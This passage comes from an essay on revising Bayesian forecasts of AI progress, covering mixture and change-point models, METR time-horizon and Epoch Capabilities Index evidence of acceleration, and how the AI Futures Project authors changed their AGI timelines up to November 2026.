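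Suppose the forecaster had given 95% to the original model and 5% to a rival that also expects 1.8 doublings a year but is much less sure, with a prior standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.3. The standard error of the measurement is 0.5 for both. The predictive standard deviations are then

original: √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58,

rival: √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58.

At 4.1, the probability density is 0.00029 under the original model and 0.088 under the rival, so the measurement favours the rival by about 306 to 1. The rival's prior odds of 1 to 19 become about 16 to 1, which raises its probability from 5% to 94%. The rival's mean moves to 3.9, and the average over both models is 3.8.

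Whether a surprise should change the model depends on the rival's spread and the measurement error, two numbers that forecasters often choose casually. The first five rows below vary the spread, and the others vary the measurement error.

| Rival's prior spread | Standard error of the measurement | Likelihood ratio for the rival | Rival's probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 34% |
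| 1.5 | 0.5 | 306 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 344 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 136 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 14 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.8 million | over 99.99% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 11 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 13% |

A rival with a spread of 0.5 is too similar to the original to explain the result much better. One with a spread of 100 easily covers the result, but it puts so much probability on absurd rates that little is left for 4.1. Forecasters therefore can't protect themselves by making the rival as vague as possible. The choice of spread matters fairly little between 1 and 10, where every rival ends up with a probability above 85%.

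The measurement error matters more. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 cuts the likelihood ratio from 306 to about 3, so the original model remains more probable. In practice, much of the disagreement about whether a surprise should overturn a model is about how accurate the measurement was.

The strict Bayesian is right that a mixture does better than a check when the forecaster has thought of the right rival, since a check reveals a problem without offering a replacement. But a mixture can fail in the same way as a single model. A measurement of 9 would have been 4.6 standard deviations from the rival's forecast too, yet Bayes' rule would still have given the rival nearly all the weight, because the original model's forecast was even further off. A forecaster with a mixture still needs to check it as a whole, because nobody can list every possibility.

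### Hypotheses that nobody had formulated

Forecasters can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that covers every explanation missing from their list. But they cannot apply Bayes' rule to it, because nobody can say how probable a measurement of 4.1 would be under an unknown explanation.

Suppose the original model starts with a probability of 90%, the wide rival with 5% and the catch-all with 5%. After the measurement, the rival is 17 times as probable as the original, whatever the catch-all's likelihood. But the catch-all's probability could be anywhere from 0%, if no unknown explanation could produce 4.1, to 90%, if the unknown explanation predicted exactly 4.1. The forecaster can therefore tell which known model is doing better, but not whether either is right.

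Another difficulty arises when someone thinks of a new explanation after seeing the data. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence and new theories. The hypothesis that the rate is exactly 4.1 fits the measurement about 2,800 times as well as the original model. If the forecaster made it up to fit the measurement, that fit is very weak evidence for it. But scientists sometimes discover a theory that explains a long-known puzzle, and it would be strange if the puzzle were then no evidence for the theory.

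*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that when people become aware of new possibilities, they take probability from the old ones in proportion to their current probabilities, so the relative likelihoods of the old ones stay the same. If the original model has 95% and the wide rival 5%, and the forecaster gives 20% to a newly discovered explanation, the other two shrink to 76% and 4%, which keeps their ratio at 19 to 1. The rule is called "reverse" because ordinary Bayesian updating preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities when others are ruled out, rather than added.

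Keeping the old ratios is reasonable if the discovery doesn't affect them, but sometimes it does. A forecaster might think a chip shortage is three times as likely to slow AI as not, then learn of a training method that needs far fewer chips. The news adds a possibility and also makes a slowdown from the shortage less likely, so the 3 to 1 ratio should fall.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, developed a rule called open-minded Bayesianism, which includes a catch-all from the start. Because the catch-all's likelihoods are unknown, they represent it by a set of probability assignments instead of one. When someone formulates a new theory, the forecaster splits the old catch-all into the new theory and a smaller catch-all. In the example with 90%, 5% and 5%, a new explanation might take four of the catch-all's five percentage points, leaving one. The ratio between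 the known models again stays the same, but here the new theory's probability comes from the catch-all.

Ordinary Bayesian updating is guaranteed to converge on the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses considered. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule for adding new theories loses this guarantee, because false theories can be added endlessly, each made to fit everything seen so far. The proposed repair assigns the past data the same probability under the new theory as the forecaster had given them at the time. Old evidence then doesn't favour the new theory, which can gain weight only by predicting later data. This is a sensible default for AI forecasting, because it is easy to invent a curve that fits a dozen points.

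None of these rules determines how much probability a new hypothesis should get. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and represent how likely those people think such a discovery is. A forecaster could base that probability on experience. If two of their last ten large errors had causes not on their list, reserving about 20% for unlisted causes would be more defensible than reserving 1%.

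### Change-point models

For a rate of progress, the most obvious missing hypothesis is that the rate changed. A change-point model adds this possibility. If y is a capability score and t is time, a simple version is

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ).

The score grows at rate b until date τ and at rate b + c afterwards, and the two lines meet at τ. Other versions allow a sudden jump or several breaks. A Bayesian treatment needs priors for τ and the size of the change and, most importantly, a prior probability that there was a break at all.

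Adding a break never worsens the fit to past data, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a break. Analysts often compare models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter by the natural logarithm of the number of data points. Half the difference between two models' BIC values is roughly the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio between whole models.

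If the rate changed once, it could change again, which forecasters easily overlook when they find a break. If a break has a 10% chance of occurring each year, there is a 41% chance of at least one more in the next five years. The next break could be a slowdown as easily as an acceleration. A forecaster who puts a break in 2024 and then draws a straight line to 2032 is assuming that there will be no more breaks in that period.

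An overall growth rate can also change when the growth rates of its components stay constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, total growth moved towards tenfold without either company's growth rate rising. Fitting a change-point model to the total would show a break, even though two steady trends explain the data better.

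### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

An apparent acceleration could mean that the process producing AI progress changed, that the measure changed, or that someone chose a convenient start date after seeing the data. METR's doubling times involve all three. In January 2026, METR published the following figures, in days.

| Models released since | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
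| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The rows differ in start date and the columns in the measure used. Because the periods overlap, the 196-day figure includes the fast years, so growth before 2024 must have been slower than that figure implies. METR did not re-test models from before 2023, so both figures in the first row use the old values for those models.

The new tasks lowered two early GPT-4 models' horizons by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the slope steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the drop from 196 to 89 days comes from changing the tasks.

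That quarter is enough to reverse the conclusion of the rate example. Its 4.1 doublings a year correspond to the 89-day doubling time. On the old tasks, the doubling time is 109 days, or 3.35 doublings a year, which is 2.7 predictive standard deviations from 1.8. The likelihood ratio for the wide rival then falls from 306 to about 8, and its probability after the measurement falls from 94% to 29%. The standard error of 0.5 is still a guess, because METR gives no interval for either doubling time since 2024. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 on the new tasks implies a standard error of about 0.3 doublings a year. The error since 2024 is probably larger, because the period is shorter and contains fewer models.

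In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had already raised the possibility that growth had been faster since 2024, so models released after that March can test the idea fairly, even though the choice of 2024 as a start date looks suspicious. METR reported that time horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months. A seven-month doubling time implies 2.4-fold growth over that period, and an 89-day doubling time implies more than eightfold. Sixfold growth is much too fast for the old trend and somewhat slow for the most extreme estimate. Later doubling-time estimates of around four months, such as the one Newsroom America reported in November 2026, also fall between the two. One would expect this if the acceleration was real but the 89-day estimate was so short partly because of its start date and tasks.

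### Errors near the top of the scale

Time horizons have another weakness that could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Estimates for the newest models depend most on METR's assumptions because those models can do nearly all the tasks. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty term that it had mistakenly added to its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

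METR also tested other assumptions on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. Under the standard curve, an AI almost never fails very short tasks. When a model fails a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. METR replaced all the failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this drop reflects the influence a few tasks can have on the estimate rather than cheating, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

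Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks also inflate the top scores, because the tasks that look longest often have overestimated lengths. Correcting for this error and leaving out the public tasks gives an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against relying on such corrections. When it added as much noise as it believed the data already contained, the effect ranged from nothing to a 150% increase.

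A rough calculation can test whether these corrections could explain the acceleration. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in its March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes in its November 2023 version. From the November version to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the horizon doubled about 3.4 times a year using the 12-hour figure and 2.9 times using 5 hours 20 minutes. Starting from the March version lowers these rates to 2.6 and 2.2. The start date affects the rate more than the corrections do, because GPT-4's horizon barely changed during those eight months. All four rates are above 1.8, though 2.2 is not far above it.

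The relationship between task length and difficulty could also distort the trend. Fithian found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the length hardly predicts difficulty for AI, so models should pass through that range quickly. The best models did so mostly during 2024, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration that year. It cannot explain the later growth on METR's old tasks, where the horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, still about three doublings a year.

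### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is a partly separate test because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. Of the 5,000 break dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it.

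The two-line model had a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line, and Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of two lines. This modest evidence would raise a 50% prior belief in a break to 85%, but a 5% prior belief only to 23%. The BIC also treats the break date as one ordinary parameter, although the search tried 5,000 candidate dates. Epoch AI did not compare the break with a smoothly accelerating curve, which might have fitted just as well.

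The date is much less certain than "8 April" suggests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the same method puts the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of those came out in September 2024, after the ECI interval ends.

The requirement that the lines meet may explain the mismatch. In Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, reasoning models started nearly five points above the non-reasoning trend and then improved by 14 points a year instead of 6. If the index jumps and then rises faster, two joined lines can fit it only by bending before the jump. The two trends in that analysis cross in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. So a break fitted to early 2024 is compatible with a change in September 2024, and its date is weak evidence about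 the cause.

Another problem is that equal steps on the ECI need not represent equal increases in ability. *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as a step from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines the size of each interval. Stretching the lower part of the ECI scale and compressing the upper part could remove the bend without changing any AI model's rank. An acceleration in the index therefore need not mean that ability is accelerating, though it is more convincing evidence when other measures show it too.

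Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for that agreement in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The analysts fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a certain date, and measured how well each predicted later models. They then added one more data point and repeated the process. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

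Progress had clearly accelerated in the first three measures. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it also has just one year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

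This is better evidence than the date search because it tests each curve on data that were not used to fit it. The test is not completely independent, since the analysts knew about reasoning models when they chose the curves. The three measures also overlap and mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Together with METR's results from after March 2025, the test makes a changed process in those fields considerably more likely than a statistical accident. It does not establish that progress accelerated generally, or whether the change was a jump, a bend or a smooth curve.

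METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled by late 2026 rests on a shorter record. METR's ratio is higher than the one in Anthropic's own system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. According to the website Globaia, this is mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The result therefore depends on the last few models as well as the base period, and it may fall or rise as more models are added.

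### Rules for revising a model

A forecaster who changes the model after every miss will fit it to noise. Someone who tracks twenty independent quantities with 95% intervals has a 64% chance of at least one miss even if every forecast is calibrated. Each repair makes the model match the past better, which the forecaster can mistake for accuracy. If they also discard the old version each time, no version lasts long enough to build a track record.

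Setting a threshold in advance helps, but any threshold trades false alarms against missed changes. In the rate example, suppose the forecaster decides to reconsider the model if a measurement is more than three predictive standard deviations from the forecast. If the model is right, this happens 0.3% of the time. If the true rate has jumped to 4.1, the forecaster will notice 86% of the time when the measurement's standard error is 0.5, but only 20% of the time when it is 1.0. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations raises the 20% to 58%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to nearly 5%. When measurements are poor, a strict threshold mostly makes the forecaster slower to recognize real changes.

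A surprise that reaches the threshold should prompt an investigation, starting with the measure of progress because it is the easiest thing to check. METR could separate the effect of its new tasks from real progress because it tested 14 models on both the old and new tasks. If it had tested only new models on the new tasks, it could not have told the two effects apart.

If the measure is sound, the forecaster can compare possible revisions on data that did not prompt them. METR tested its own curves this way by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results. METR normally fits a separate slope for each AI, but a simpler version with one slope for all of them predicted the missing results best. Separate slopes fit the known data better but made the predictions slightly worse. To test a forecast over time, the forecaster can publish the revised model's predictions,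 leave the model unchanged, and score both it and the old model as results come in to see whether the revision helped.

Epoch AI's September trend could serve as such a test. It gives a 90% chance that a model setting a new record on 1 January 2027 would score between 166.2 and 176.4. A record well outside that range would be a reason to reconsider the straight line. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November 2026 report on moving the ECI to a new Bayesian method, so a score published in January may not be on the same scale as the forecast. A fair test requires either calculating the January score with the old method or refitting the September trend with the new one using only data available in September.

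## How did the AI 2027 authors revise their forecasts?

The AI Futures Project is the best-documented case of forecasters revising an explicit model of AI progress, because it has published its models, changed them several times and usually explained why. The members with the longest records are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. In November 2026 both moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

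*AI 2027* is a story in which a leading AI company fully automates coding in March 2027 and goes on to build superintelligence. Its authors did not expect these exact events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that any specific claim in such a story is unlikely, and recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the story's account of the goals AIs develop. The story's dates were also earlier than the authors' median forecasts for AGI, which were then 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Some newspapers later exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds by comparing the story's dates with their new medians.

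### The April 2025 models and titotal's critique

Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, built two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In the time-horizon extension model, they chose the time horizon such an AI would need and estimated how long METR's trend would take to reach it, assuming that AI would speed up research in the meantime. In the benchmarks-plus-gaps model, they estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work, such as larger code bases and slower feedback. The two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

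In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. His main target was an assumption that the time horizon might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, an endless series of doublings takes only

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, no matter how short it was at the start. The table shows how long it takes to reach one month of human work (167 hours) from two starting points.

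| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 76 months | 40 months |

Under steady growth, an AI that starts with a time horizon 60 times shorter reaches the target horizon two and a half years later. Under superexponential growth the delay is less than nine months, so the forecast date depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measured ability of current AI. Titotal also argued that many other curves fitted METR's few data points, and that the AI 2027 curve didn't match earlier measurements when he extended it back in time.

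AI 2027 gave a reason to expect the time-horizon trend to bend upwards. An AI with all the abilities of a skilled person should be able to handle tasks of any length, so its time horizon would have to become infinite at some finite level of ability. Someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one. This is a good argument for superexponential growth at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has already started or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

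Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change partly to the corrections and partly to a METR trial, published that month, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. He did not say how much each contributed.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. As AI does more of the coding, a company makes faster progress and builds better AI. AI can also improve in research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run. The model's first milestone was the Automated Coder (AC), which is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

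The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the April models had. Changes in the modelling accounted for more of this shift than new data did. In particular, the authors now expected AI to speed up research much less before coding was fully automated. Lifland had already moved his median for AGI from 2033 to 2035 in November, after seeing the model's intermediate results.

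The AI Futures Model still used time horizon to determine how capable AI must be to reach AC. By August 2026 the group considered this a serious weakness. Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did, and people still disagreed about how superexponential the trend would be. Titotal's objection therefore applied to the new model too. After the group published an update in April 2026, its forecast dates moved only slightly earlier by August.

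### Coding uplift, revenue and time horizon

The AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizon in August 2026. The one it weighted most heavily was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at AC and D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, then AC arrives after

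D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 puts AC in May 2028. The table shows how this date changes when one estimate changes.

| Estimate changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
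| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | April 2030 |

Today's uplift matters most, and the evidence on it was poor. The figure of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

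The two lowest figures come from a METR study of 57 programmers. METR (2026) warned that the true speed-up could be much higher for programmers and tasks not in the study, since people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. The study began in August 2025, so its results were also out of date by August 2026. If uplift was 1.2 at the end of 2025 and uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 1.6 by mid-August 2026.

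Staff surveys may be more useful for estimating the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. If staff overstated uplift minus 1 by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would still be right. The group lengthened its estimate to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in that period, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly. Deferring to them made his date about six months later.

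For the revenue method, the group took the historical trend of the leading AI company's revenue growing tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI, and extended it to the revenue it would expect at AC. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The group's median estimates were that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

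Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from the uplift, revenue and time horizon methods, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and they all depended on the same model of how AI speeds up research. The group said it had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though it might have subconsciously favoured its existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his inputs for it.

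### Grading the scenario

In early 2026 the authors also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. But seven of the predictions were about computing power, so the authors preferred to average across categories, which gave 58% to 66%.

At 65% of the pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. One exception was the race between companies. They had expected the leader to be three to nine months ahead, but now estimated a lead of at most two months.

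By August 2026 their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some old predictions in the meantime, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the rise does not by itself show that progress sped up. AI 2027 also had China consolidating its AI companies by mid-2026, which they admitted had not happened.

They calculated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the story's pace. Dividing the 23 months between the story's publication and March 2027 by 0.75 gives a date of about November 2027, so their earlier date must depend on more than the 75% figure.

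The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmarks and data centres rather than what AI could do in the real world. *AI 2027*'s authors themselves estimated that AI's effect on software research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than data centre construction, but it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, and that speed-up drives the events of *AI 2027*.

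### The November 2026 revision

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported a large change in their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They shifted their emphasis from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for SAR, with a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Now every forecaster in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

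METR considered its estimate of a twofold acceleration rough and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's lower figure and 2.4 for its higher one.

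A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is much larger than it may seem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Even if they were right, research would not go 12 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power and time to run.

The group calculated that the 1.7 speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, it had judged that events overall were behind the scenario, and in its first grading, AI's effect on software research had been the furthest behind of the main measures. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The group then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

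| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the exponential trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

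Davidson's model gives this date only if software improvements alone can keep the feedback loop accelerating. The dates are within about a year and a half of each other, but several of the methods use the same recent information about Anthropic. If METR or Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI was helping, that error would make several of the dates too early.

### Filtering the old model

The February 2027 date comes from a kind of Bayesian updating. Lifland and colleagues left the AI Futures Model and its priors unchanged, ran the model many times and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR arrived later, because most of the runs that matched METR's estimate had been growing even faster than these two figures imply.

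This filtering treats the 1.7 as known. If METR's evidence were instead ten times as likely in the runs that reached 1.7 as in the others, the probability of those fast runs would rise from 4% to only 29%. It would exceed 50% only if the evidence were more than 24 times as likely in them. METR's wide range is a reason to doubt that the evidence was that strong.

A result this improbable can also mean that the model is wrong. The group considered changing the model's inputs and its structure, but called its analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The February 2027 date therefore depends on a small fraction of runs of a model that its builders suspected was wrong. Most of the simple methods, which do not use the full model, give somewhat later dates.

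Zvi Mowshowitz claimed to have been less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argued that anyone making a major update had made a mistake earlier, because the companies had already been warning that progress was fast. He noted that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. But by his account, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and many people at METR had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz did not cite a probability that he had published beforehand, so his claim to have been less surprised cannot be scored against the group's 4%.

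### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. METR had seen internal benchmark scores, staff surveys, and records of training methods and computing power, and had interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

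METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions would make the public rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff still disagreed about what the evidence meant. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence, but readers cannot confirm this.

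Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what caused the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though he found it hard to say by how much, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis. His argument for secrecy is reasonable, but the estimate remains just as uncertain for outside forecasters.

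The published evidence supports a slightly smaller change. Mowshowitz reports that without the newest internal models, the ratio for Anthropic's benchmark index was about 1.7 instead of 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the smaller acceleration, it contributed a speed-up of about 1.5, which would still surprise anyone who expected 1.15 to 1.3.

METR also warned that its estimate might be too high, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because other changes at Anthropic probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

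Secrecy may also help explain why the August forecasts missed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. A forecasting model can be wrong because its builders lack information that a company has kept private. Changing the model's structure would not fix this, although a wider distribution could have allowed for it.

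### The medians from 2018 to 2026

The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians changed. Unless a row names another milestone, the dates are for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last column sorts their stated reasons for each change into five groups: data, parameters, structure, error correction and deference to others. Some rows could reasonably go in more than one group.

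| Forecaster and date | Median | Main reason | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 | First forecast |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 | Not recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" | None given | Not recorded |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None given | Not recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Changed around the time he joined OpenAI | Not recorded |
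| February 2025 | 2028 | Benchmarks-plus-gaps argument; slower gains from pretraining | Structure, data |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Conversation with Greenblatt | Deference |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | Data |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI Futures Model | Structure |
| August 2026 | End of 2028, for SAR | Uplift and revenue methods | Structure, parameters |
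| November 2026 | 2027, for SAR | METR's report | Data |
| Lifland, 2021 | 2060 | Similar to Holden Karnofsky's view | First forecast |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Faster progress on two benchmarks | Data |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4; perhaps Ajeya Cotra's 2022 update | Data, deference |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Deference |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early model results; high RE-Bench scores | Structure, data |
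| April 2025 | 2031 | The two April models | Structure |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's programmer trial | Error correction, data |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model | Structure |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Finished model, adjusted by judgement | Structure |
| November 2026 | 2027, for SAR | METR's report | Data |

Data explain only part of the changes in the forecasts. Between December 2024 and November 2025, every change in Lifland's median involved building or correcting a model. Kokotajlo's largest change, from about 2050 to 2030 within a year, has no recorded reason, and part of it may come from switching to a different milestone. The two forecasters' changes are also not independent. Kokotajlo's change in February 2025 followed an argument that Lifland had helped develop, and Lifland thinks the people around him influenced his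 dates in 2024.

The last rows are not comparable with the earlier ones. SAR should arrive before AGI, so a median of 2028 for SAR is compatible with a later median for AGI. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which only some members assumed before. Leaving out deliberate slowdowns should make the forecast dates earlier. It also makes the forecasts difficult to score if governments or companies do slow AI down, because nobody can observe when the milestone would otherwise have arrived.

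### Did Lifland's judgement improve on the model?

In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although his model gave December 2028. He allowed extra time because the model might rest on confused reasoning or leave out something important. By August 2026, he was glad he had done so and thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. He still planned to set his AC dates later than the new model's, but by a smaller margin, because that model was better tested.

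No superhuman coder had arrived, so Lifland could only compare his old forecast with his new expectations. Three months later, those expectations had shifted earlier. If a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027, a superhuman coder should arrive by then too, and the model's forecast of December 2028 would be closer than Lifland's adjusted forecast of 2030, though both would be too late. On absolute error, Lifland's adjustment improves on the model only if a superhuman coder arrives after about September 2029.

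In January 2026 he put AC about a year and a half later than the AI Futures Model did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier. The model left out AI's help with hardware design and the wider economy, so he thought it showed progress after AC as too slow. If the November forecasts are right, he was right to move AGI earlier but should not have moved AC later.

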